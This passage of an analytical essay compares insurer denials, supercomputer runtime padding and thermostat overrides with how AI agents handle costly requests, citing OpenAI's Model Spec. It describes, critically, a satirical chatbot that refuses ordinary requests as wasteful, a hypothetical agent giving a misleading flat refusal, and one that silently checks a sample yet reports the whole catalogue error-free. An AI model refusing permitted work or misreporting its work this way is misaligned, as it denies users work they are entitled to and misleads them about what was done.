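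Doctors and patients can also have a chatbot draft an appeal, which would change how to interpret the success rate. By the override calculation, people who can draft an appeal in five minutes instead of two hours have reason to appeal weaker cases. Suppose that people used to appeal 10 of every 100 denials and win 8, but with a chatbot's help they appeal 40 and win 20. The success rate falls from 80% to 50%, although the denials are the same and 12 more patients get their treatment. An insurer could still present the fall as proof that its denials had improved. The actual fall from 80.7% to 67% is not evidence of this effect, given the differences between the two datasets.

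A chatbot could also lead doctors to misstate a case unintentionally. If it adds a typical symptom that the patient never had and the doctor signs the letter without noticing, the insurer receives a false reason.

### The dispute between insurers and physicians

Insurers argue that somebody has to check requests because doctors and patients pay little of the cost of what they ask for. There is fairly strong evidence that review can save money for some services. Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips. It extended the policy nationwide after the trial met its conditions on cost, access and quality. Medicare also reviews operations that may be cosmetic, including nose surgery, the one treatment for which almost none of Freeman's internists would lie. And insurers can't rely on a doctor's word alone if a quarter of doctors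 have exaggerated to get coverage.

Physicians reply that they have examined the patient and the insurer has not, and they point to the delays and paperwork. In a KFF poll from July 2025, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a treatment, service or drug in the past two years. Doctors can respond to this burden by avoiding patients whose insurance creates it. *Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* found that payment disputes reduced access to care for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, about as much as differences in payment rates did. The study used billing records, so it is evidence of behaviour, but the disputes came after treatment, not before.

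Insurers tend to emphasise doctors who evade correct refusals, while physicians tend to emphasise patients who accept wrong ones. The figures don't show how often either happens. Requests approved on the basis of a false reason are counted among the 48.7 million that insurers approved in full in 2024, and wrong denials that nobody disputed are counted among the 3.6 million that were not appealed. If only a tenth of those 3.6 million denials were wrong, the wrong denials left unchallenged would nearly equal all the denials that insurers overturned.

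An insurer that demands more documents will catch some doctors who give false reasons, but it will also turn away honest ones who lack the time to send them. A doctor willing to exaggerate can avoid much of this paperwork by reporting a more serious condition at the start, so a burdensome process favours her patients over those of an honest colleague. Apgar, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports that Freeman and colleagues favoured broader appeals and more open discussion between doctors, patients and insurers. Easier appeals would correct more wrong denials and give doctors less reason to lie, but insurers would have to review more weak cases.

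## Schedulers and thermostats that postpone requests

Supercomputer schedulers postpone requests rather than reject them, as do smart thermostats that cut back air conditioning on hot afternoons. A scheduler selects which job to run partly based on how long each user says their job will take. Users can therefore sometimes influence the decision by changing their estimates, much as doctors can sometimes change an insurer's decision by reporting a different reason for a treatment. Most of the evidence on both systems comes from logs of user behavior, but some of the scheduling results come from a survey or from simulations that replay old logs.

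### Queues, gaps and killed jobs

To run a job on a supercomputer, a user requests a number of processors for a length of time. The simplest scheduler starts jobs in order of arrival. If the next job needs more processors than are free, it waits, and the free processors sit idle. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, report that machines scheduled this way typically use only 50% to 80% of their capacity.

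Backfilling puts short jobs into these gaps. In EASY, a scheduler from Argonne National Laboratory that many others copied, it works like this:

1. Every user states how long her job will run.
2. The scheduler calculates when enough processors will be free for the first job in the queue, and reserves them from that time.
3. It searches the rest of the queue for a job that can use the idle processors without delaying the reservation, and starts it.
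4. It kills any job that exceeds its stated time, since the job might otherwise hold up the one with the reservation.

A killed job loses its work unless the program saved its progress along the way.

Suppose a machine has ten processors and three jobs arrive almost together. Job A needs six processors for three hours, B needs all ten for four hours, and C needs four for five hours. A's user knows her job usually takes three hours but occasionally five. The machine is empty, so A will start immediately whatever estimate she gives. If she states three hours, the scheduler could kill her job before it finishes, so she pads the estimate to six.

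| Stated times | A runs | B runs | C runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 3 hours, C 5 hours | Hours 0–3 | Hours 3–7 | Hours 7–12 |
| A 6 hours, C 5 hours | Hours 0–3 | Hours 5–9 | Hours 0–5 |
| A 6 hours, C 7 hours | Hours 0–3 | Hours 3–7 | Hours 7–12 |

When A's user pads the runtime estimate, the scheduler reserves the machine for B from hour 6 and lets C start in the gap. A then finishes early, but C is still running, so B starts two hours later than it would have, though B's user had no part in the decision. If C's user also pads her estimate, C no longer fits in the gap. Four processors sit idle for three hours, and C's user gets her result at hour 12 instead of hour 5. She might have chosen differently if she had known how long the gap would be, but users generally don't know that when they submit a job.

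### How long users say their jobs will take

Mu'alem and Feitelson compared stated and actual run times for about 175,000 jobs on three IBM supercomputers. Many jobs used exactly 100% of their stated time, but this was not evidence of accurate estimates, because the scheduler had killed about 95% or more of these jobs. The killed jobs made up between 4% and 13% of all jobs, depending on the machine. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, a job was about as likely to use a tenth of its stated time as half or nearly all of it.

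Mu'alem and Feitelson conclude that users care much more about keeping their jobs from being killed than about helping the scheduler. That is plausible, but the logs don't record users' reasons, and users who didn't know how long their jobs would take could produce much the same pattern.

The gap between requested and used time remains large on newer machines. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) reports that the median job on Theta, an Argonne supercomputer with records from 2017 to 2023, used 36.5% of its requested time. On MetaCentrum, the Czech national computing network, the figure for 2023 was 3.5%, equivalent to a job with a 24-hour limit finishing in 50 minutes. Some of this may not be deliberate padding, because many systems apply a default limit when the user states none. Even with generally generous limits, 4.9% of MetaCentrum's jobs hit their limit or had no recorded finish.

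### Asking for better estimates

In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) asked supercomputer users for a second estimate of their job's runtime. This estimate could not get the job killed, and users were offered a reward for accuracy. About half of them gave a better estimate, but average inaccuracy fell only from 61% to 57%, according to Lee's dissertation, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*. This suggests that fear of a killed job is not the main reason for poor estimates.

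This is strong evidence against the idea that users know the right answer and hide it, but it doesn't show that the threat is harmless. A user who could always state six hours never had to learn whether her job takes two or four, and she can't find out while answering a single survey question. Users might do better after months of feedback on their own jobs, if they wanted it.

### Letting the computer predict

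People often run the same programs repeatedly, so a scheduler can estimate run times from its own records. Mu'alem and Feitelson tried this with a cautious formula, the average of similar past runs plus one and a half standard deviations. A scheduler using it would still have killed 19% of the jobs they tested, and they judged the approach unworkable.

Schedulers use a user's runtime estimate both to plan and to decide when to kill the job. *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) proposes keeping the estimate as the kill time but planning with a prediction, the average length of the user's last two completed jobs. If a job outlasts its prediction, the scheduler extends the planned runtime, up to the user's estimate, and lets the job continue. Without that correction, the better predictions made performance much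 worse, because the scheduler kept planning to use processors that were still busy.

In simulations with logs from four machines, average accuracy rose from 31–47% to about 60%. Average waiting time fell by 10% to 26%, and by 10% to 33% when the scheduler also filled each gap with the shortest suitable job. On the largest machine, the average wait dropped from 130 minutes to 87. But more jobs started later than their first reservation (1.3% to 3.8%, up from 0.1% to 1.5%), although the average delay was shorter.

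With this design, padding does much less damage, so the scheduler no longer depends on users' honesty or skill. But Tsafrir and colleagues did not test how users would respond, and their simulations assume that users would behave as they did under the old rules. A user who learned how the prediction worked could run two trivial jobs first, so that the scheduler would predict a short runtime for her next job and move it forward.

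Mu'alem and Feitelson had found, oddly, that doubling every user's estimate usually improved the queue slightly, cutting the average time from submission to completion by 1% to 3% under EASY. In the three-job example, A's padding likewise lowers the average finishing time from 7 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 40 minutes. According to Tsafrir and colleagues, loose estimates help because they delay the first job's start and let shorter jobs run ahead of it. The scheduler can get the same benefit more fairly by choosing short jobs openly. Lee disputes in a dissertation that inaccuracy helps at all, because inaccurate estimates reduced performance in simulations that counted how much users valued getting their results sooner.

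Other researchers have tried to shorten the limits, which would keep reservations firm but again risks killing jobs before they finish. Xu and colleagues trained a model whose predictions for Theta were very close on average but too short for 48% of jobs. They then added a margin, based partly on each user's record, large enough to cover 90% of past shortfalls. That should leave limits too short for about 5% of jobs, and the actual figures were 4.3% on Theta and 5% to 7% on four other systems.

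Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues (2026) tested a more cautious rule in *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*, using records of 35 million jobs from Fugaku in Japan and Eagle in the United States. The rule halves a user's limit only when the predicted run time is less than a tenth of it, so a job with a 24-hour limit that is predicted to take two hours would get 12. With an extra margin for unfamiliar jobs, the rule removed 20% of the excess time on Fugaku and 26% on Eagle, and would have killed 0.9% and 0.6% of jobs, respectively.

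On a machine like Fugaku, which ran 24 million jobs in about three years, even 0.9% would mean killing more than 200,000 jobs that had finished safely under their users' padded limits. Romero-Ugalde and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have waited less in return.

### How a thermostat programme works

Electricity companies face a similar shortage on hot afternoons, when many homes run their air conditioning at once. Some pay customers to let them adjust the thermostat during "events" that last a few hours. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the programme at Sacramento's municipal utility, which had about 28,900 participants in 2025. A household gets up to $50 for joining and, on the standard plan, $25 at the end of each summer. The utility can call up to 15 events between June and September, each lasting no more than four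 hours. The thermostat cools the house a little before an event and then lets it get warmer than usual, so the air conditioner runs less. Anyone who is too hot can turn the temperature back down.

Some thermostats, such as ecobee's, also have a slider that lets people set in advance how many degrees of change they will allow. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that 13.6% of 112,983 homes had joined through this feature, and that about 80% of those accepted a change of 2°F or more. A household that accepts 2°F in spring may still object on an August afternoon when someone is ill or guests are coming, and it can then use the override.

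Consent to remote thermostat control means little if people don't know they have given it. In June 2021, the Houston television station KHOU reported that some residents had found their homes unexpectedly warm because a company had turned up their thermostats remotely. They had joined Smart Savers Texas, a programme that entered them into a prize draw in return for this control, and had not realised what they were agreeing to. EnergyHub, which ran the programme, replied that every participant had accepted the terms and could opt out. Someone who doesn't know about the programme may think the air conditioner is broken. If she turns the temperature down, the log records an override, even though she wasn't knowingly rejecting the company's adjustment.

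### How often people override

In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, Sarran and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 6,389 North American thermostats from the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The override rate was 12.9%. It depended especially on the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, how often the household normally changed its settings, and its experience of earlier events.

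A pilot by American electricity cooperatives, described in NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), found opt-out rates of 13% in summer and 6% in winter. But *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which used data donated by ecobee customers, found that users overrode 35% of the adjustments. Programmes differ in how far they change the temperature, for how long and in what weather, so no single rate is normal. Utilities may also remove households that override often, which would lower the rate even if no one were more comfortable.

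Override rates also depend on whether a study counts events or households. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 estimate that up to 30% of households override. That is not necessarily worse than 12.9%, because if a random 12.9% of homes overrode each of 15 events, 87% of homes would do so at least once. In practice, some households override repeatedly and others never do. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 enrolled households, found that a household's previous overrides were among the factors that influenced its later ones.

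People who are very uncomfortable act quickly. In data from 27,764 thermostats, *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* found that users who moved the setting by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, while those who moved it by 8°F took about 15 minutes. These times cover only people who overrode the setting, so they don't show what share of users would tolerate each change. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* adds that discomfort builds up over time and that some changes are part of a household's routine, so an evening adjustment during a demand response event may have nothing to do with the event.

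People can be uncomfortable with a thermostat's automatic changes and still seldom override them. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, randomly encouraged households to switch on a feature that reduces cooling when electricity is most expensive. The feature made homes warmer than people preferred, mainly for those usually at home during the day, yet they seldom overrode it. They may have thought the saving was worth some discomfort, or they may not have got round to changing the setting.

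People save less electricity when saving it takes effort. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the timing of electricity-saving events for each household in three programmes. Households with fully automatic systems cut their use five times as much as those that had to act themselves, even if only through an app. Much of the success of automatic programmes therefore comes from people leaving the automatic settings in place, which makes clear consent at the start more important.

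### Whether households leave

In Sacramento's surveys, 6% of participants on the standard plan said they were unlikely to stay, as did 4% of those on an optional plan with higher prices during events. These answers are only intentions, but membership of the optional plan roughly indicates how many people left, because the utility recruited nobody to it in 2024 or 2025. Membership fell from 657 in 2023 to 606 in 2024 and 573 in 2025, a loss of 13% in two years. Some of the households that left had probably moved house. The utility had also invited only customers likely to save money on the plan, so other customers might leave faster.

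Utility Dive reports that dropout rates across such programmes remain high, even though the average event shortened from nearly three hours in 2021 to less than two and a half in 2024. Shorter events should reduce overrides, given Sarran and colleagues' findings on duration, but may not keep people enrolled if they joined for a one-time payment.

### Padding compared with opting out

A supercomputer user who requests three hours for a job that needs three hours and ten minutes can lose all her work, so she has reason to request six hours every time, even for the many jobs that will take three. A household that finds one event too hot can turn the temperature down and still take part in the next. It may forfeit a payment, and on Sacramento's optional plan it pays an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, or at most $4.50 extra to run a 3-kilowatt air conditioner through a three-hour event. Unlike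 an AI usage limit, which applies however urgent the request is, the thermostat override lets people use electricity when they need it most.

The household also has little reason to exaggerate its needs beforehand, because it can correct a bad decision later. If the utility asked everyone each morning for the highest temperature they could bear and held them to it, people would presumably start giving lower numbers.

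Overrides also give the utility information that padding would hide. For one event in 2025, Sacramento's utility looked at how long each household had kept saving electricity in earlier events. It put homes that had saved for two hours but not a third into a group with a two-hour event.

A scheduler can't simply copy the thermostat's override button, because a job that runs past its allotted time may delay someone with a reservation. The design by Tsafrir and colleagues offers some of the same flexibility by letting a job run longer than predicted without being killed. Thermostat programmes can tolerate individual overrides more easily because one home has little effect, but they also have trouble if many people override at once.

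### The savings that survive

Sarran and colleagues found that overrides cut the expected reduction in demand by a percentage roughly equal to the override rate. Most of the reduction therefore remains at an override rate of 12.9%, but much more of it is lost at 35%. In the ecobee study, overrides raised consumption during peak periods. The average can also make a programme look better than it is, because overrides depend on the outdoor temperature and the grid may need the reduction most on the hottest days. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* warns that ignoring overrides could greatly overstate the value of such programmes to the electricity system.

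The reduction also shrinks during an event, even in homes where nobody touches the thermostat, because the air conditioner has to start again once the house has warmed to its new setting. By the fourth hour, the reduction may be only a fraction of what it was in the first. For planning, Sacramento's utility can count only the reduction in the lowest hour. If a hypothetical home cut its use by 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 kilowatts over four hours, the average would be 0.63, but the utility could count only 0.3.

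The most lasting benefit is a lower peak in the early hours of an event. Total electricity savings are smaller because air conditioners use extra power to cool homes before and after the event. To make the reduction last, Sacramento began staggering events across homes in 2023, so that some homes started cutting their use as the first ones warmed up. Liddell and colleagues report that the combined reduction became steadier each year.

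## Designing refusals that people neither ignore nor evade

OpenAI's written rules for AI agents leave a model little room to decline a feasible task as wasteful, but it can show the price or environmental impact, or ask before an expensive step. The arrangement resembles a thermostat programme, in which a household agrees in advance how far the utility may adjust the temperature but can still turn it down on a hot day. The evidence on these alternatives to refusal is mixed. A study of prices recorded what users did, while a study of environmental messages asked what they intended to do.

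### OpenAI's rules for infeasible and costly tasks

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that a model that can't follow an instruction should tell the user and then attempt the rest of the request, refusing outright only if there is no way to proceed. By default, the model also should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which the Spec treats as lying. An agent that checked a tenth of a file and reported on the whole file without saying so would break that rule.

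But a model may be unable to identify what it has left out. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of the history, and the user may not know which parts the model can still use.

The Spec tells a model to refuse a request only when the "chain of command" requires it. The chain ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers (businesses that build products on the model), and developers' instructions above users'. A developer could therefore cap each user's spending, and the model would have to decline a job that exceeded the cap. The model should not refuse a question because it judges the answer not worth the electricity. It may politely object if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

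Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model must not pursue revenue for the company. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model replies that the free plan may still serve her well. The rule matters when a model declines a job as too big for a user's plan, because she may take the refusal for a sales pitch.

For larger jobs, the Spec requires the user and the agent to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, how much time and money it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In its example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that is right. If an agent can't finish within the agreed scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider one.

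OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also quotes a passage from the new text warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In the intercom example, the agent could tell the manager that she might regret spending $600 to find a $20 kettle, but it could not use that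 prediction as a reason to decline.

Users can now also explicitly override the Spec's rule about controlling side effects, such as spending money. Mowshowitz regrets the change but considers the new Spec similar to the old one overall. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Anyone with the conversation log can check whether a model obeyed a rule such as "say which instruction you couldn't follow." But character may matter more in cases that no rule covers, such as a job that turns out to be ten times larger than the user thought.

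Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour. In its own tests, OpenAI found 72% compliance with the Spec for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still be poor at admitting what it had left undone.

### Showing a price or a quota

Science Says' *Show the cost of each AI prompt*, a newsletter summary of an image-generation study, recommends messages such as "you've used 8% of your limit". The study did not test such messages.

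Wang and Lee (2026), in *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, analysed more than 1.8 million prompts from two image generators, Midjourney and BlueWillow. Midjourney had ended its free trial, which introduced a cost for using it. Wang and Lee compared the change in behaviour there with the change at BlueWillow over the same period. If M and B are the averages for some behaviour on the two platforms, before (1) and after (2) the trial ended, the estimated effect is

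(M₂ − M₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

The subtraction removes trends common to both platforms, assuming the platforms would otherwise have changed in parallel. The researchers also have to distinguish users who changed their habits from casual users who left because they didn't want to pay.

After the change, users relied less on random variations and more on refining their own prompts, although some of this refining was more expensive. Wang and Lee infer that users wanted more control and were not simply trying to spend less. Users also tended to wait to request random variations until they had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

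The effects were modest. According to Science Says, people spent 5% more time writing prompts and 8% less time generating variants of the same image. They also seemed more satisfied with the results, but the researchers inferred this from actions such as enlarging an image, not from asking users.

This is good evidence that people work more carefully when a request costs them something, but much weaker evidence that a quota display would make them more careful, because a subscriber who sees "8% used" pays nothing extra for the next request. Cleveland Clinic's notices about expensive laboratory tests are a closer test of whether showing a price changes behavior, since the doctors who saw them weren't paying, but the hospital had no comparison group.

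A display can also make people too cautious. The 3D modellers who avoided features to save credits wanted to know how many a particular click would use. They could see this from a price beside the button, but not from a running total.

### Showing the environmental cost

*Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows* (Lundeberg, 2026) describes a study published in *Science Communication* in which Cheng Chen and colleagues tested two ways of making people think about the environment before generating an image. One showed users persuasive messages about AI's environmental effects. The other made them search for existing images and specify details of the image they wanted.

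The extra steps made people more inclined to use AI responsibly. The messages increased their trust but tended not to affect their intentions. A company that displays the energy used by each request could therefore gain trust without persuading anyone to make fewer requests.

Lundeberg, writing for Chen's university, says systems that ask users to pause are "likely to reduce unnecessary AI use". The results he describes concern intentions, so they don't establish that use would fall. The extra steps also required effort while offering a useful alternative. Someone who finds a suitable photograph no longer needs to generate an image, and that might work just as well if the system did the searching. Making every user search would waste the time of those who need a new image.

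*Is your request worthy enough?*, Sanni's proposal for a workshop at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes WorthyAI, a customised version of ChatGPT that Sanni built to refuse wasteful requests outright. WorthyAI estimates a request's energy, water and social impact before deciding whether to answer. It first expresses reluctance, then gives its estimate, sometimes asks about the user's motives, and finally prints ANSWER or REFUSE. It generally refuses basic writing help, quick searches and decorative images, but may answer deeper or ethical questions. After a refusal, it suggests doing the task offline or consulting a professional.

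WorthyAI is satire meant to make people smile or feel uncomfortable about relying on chatbots, and the proposal reports no results from users. Sanni acknowledges that a very short answer would be better for the environment than WorthyAI's satirical performance. If the user then asks another chatbot, the refusal adds to the total computing used. WorthyAI also judges requests largely by type, so it could turn away a designer who needs a decorative image for work while answering an idle question about ethics.

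### Asking before an expensive step

Asking the user to confirm a step leaves the decision with her but takes her time. It can be worthwhile only if the cost of the step, multiplied by the chance that she will cancel it, is greater than the cost of interrupting her. If she cancels one step in 20 and an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of her time, the agent should not ask about steps that cost less than $10. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because a cancelled step would usually have produced something of value.

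The calculation assumes that she reads the question. OpenAI warns in the Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically, but gives no data for this. The Iowa hospital's general warning about duplicate tests may have failed for other reasons. Still, r will probably fall if an agent asks too often, and interruptions will then be worthwhile only for even more expensive steps.

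Agreeing on a budget at the start avoids most of this. In the London example, the user approves one plan covering flights, a hotel and transfers, and the agent needs to check back only if it can't stay within $4,000. This works well when the agent can estimate the cost in advance. When it can't, it could first ask for a small budget to try part of the job, then estimate the total from the result.

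The closest behavioural evidence comes from hospital soft stops, which are alerts that clinicians can override. Their results varied so widely that an agent's designers can't assume a confirmation box will work. The box needs to include information that could change the user's mind, such as the earlier test result in UCLA's alert or an unexpected price.

### Who should judge whether a task is worth doing

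One reason to leave the decision to the user is that she knows what the result is for. Renaming 4,000 photographs may look unimportant to an agent even when they are evidence for a court hearing the next day. If she is paying for the work, a refusal also stops her from spending her own money on it.

OpenAI also makes an argument about its own power in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI already decides how much computing each subscription includes, but those published limits apply to everyone on the plan. A model that judged whether a task was worthwhile would have to assess each person's reasons.

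However, users can misjudge what AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,691 people, using 24 tasks that took less than five minutes without AI. The researchers recorded both what people did and what other participants predicted.

In the first experiment, people used a chatbot on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted 33%. On the easier version of each task, people used it 38% of the time, compared with a prediction of 20%. Some used the chatbot to add 27 and 56, or to name the colour made by mixing white and black.

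In the second experiment, participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. They spent much of the time writing prompts, even though they copied 41% of them directly from the instructions.

Experience using AI did not correct the mistake. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on later tasks. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also more likely to believe it saved time.

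Some of this use may still have been worthwhile. In the second experiment, AI reduced people's reported mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 they had expected. Someone who is tired might reasonably spend ten extra seconds to avoid thinking. The tasks were also short enough that writing a prompt took up much of the time, so the results provide little evidence about whether people misjudge the value of a job that would take them a week.

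Even if the user's estimates are poor, the agent's may be worse. Garikaparthi's agents badly misjudged their own working time, and an agent knows less than the user about what the result is worth to her. It makes sense for the agent to report what it can measure, such as the resources a short trial uses, and for the user to decide whether the result justifies them. The agent could also mention when a task would probably be quicker by hand. That might correct the error that Yu and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

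The user's judgement is not enough when other people bear the cost. In the earlier example of a $30 job for which the user pays $2, accurate information gives her no reason to stop. Somebody has to charge her more or limit what she can use.

An agent could instead ask what a job is for and approve only important purposes, but this would give users a reason to exaggerate, as some doctors do with insurers. A fixed weekly allowance avoids this because the purpose doesn't matter, although it can block an urgent job at the end of the week. Charging users lets urgent jobs through but favours people with more money. An allowance with the option to buy more is a reasonable compromise for most commercial services. Within an organisation, the people who share the budget can set the limit and hear appeals, as Cleveland Clinic's doctors did with their list of restricted tests.

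### One request and three replies

Suppose a librarian asks an agent to check each of a million catalogue records individually for errors. The numbers here are invented.

The agent could give a flat refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't check a million records individually." This is misleading, because the agent could do the job but has declined it as using too much computing. The refusal doesn't give that reason, so the librarian can't dispute it. She may send the records in 1,000 batches of 1,000, which would use at least as much computing as the original request.

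Alternatively, the agent could read a random sample of 1,000 records, find nothing wrong, and reply, "I've checked the catalogue and found no errors." Silently reducing the task like this is worse, because the librarian has no reason to look further. If a share f of the records is faulty, the chance that the sample contains none of them is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. If the catalogue has 1,000 faulty records, f is 0.1% and the agent would miss them all 37% of the time.

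A better reply would begin with a short trial:

> "I can check all one million records individually, but I estimate it would cost $6,000 and take 14 days. So far I've checked only 500 records, chosen at random, which cost $3 and took ten minutes. I could instead run a simple program over the whole catalogue to find missing fields and impossible dates, then read only the records it flags. That would probably cost between $150 and $370 and take less than a day, but it would miss errors that look normal, such as a wrong but plausible year. You can reply 'all' for the full check or 'flagged' for the cheaper one. I'll stop and ask you if the cost goes more than 20% over the estimate."

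The full estimate is the trial multiplied by 2,000. For the cheaper option, suppose the program flagged 20 of the 500 records, or 4%. With a trial of that size, the rate for the whole catalogue could be roughly 2.6% to 6.1%, which at 0.6 cents per record gives the range in the reply. That range excludes the small cost of running the program.

The evidence for the reply's features varies:

| Feature | Tested or inferred |
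| --- | --- |
| Gives a reason | Tested in ratings. Reasons made rare chatbot refusals less unpopular, but none of them cited cost. |
| States the price | Partly tested. Cleveland Clinic reports fewer expensive tests after price notices, and Wang and Lee studied an actual charge. |
| Explains the basis of the estimate | Inferred. UCLA's alert showed doctors the earlier result, but the trial did not test this feature separately. |
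| Offers a cheaper option | Partly tested. People rated robots' and chatbots' alternatives, and Chen's participants had to look for existing images. |
| States what remains unchecked | Inferred. It follows OpenAI's rule against withholding important information. |
| Allows the user to proceed anyway | Tested in behaviour. Hospital soft stops allow this, with very uneven results. |
| Stops if the cost exceeds a limit | Inferred. It follows OpenAI's rule about an agreed scope. |

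The librarian can approve the full check herself by replying "all" only if she controls the money. If the library is paying, the agent should send the same estimate to whoever controls the budget, along with her reason for wanting the full check. If that person doesn't answer quickly, the librarian may start sending the records in batches.
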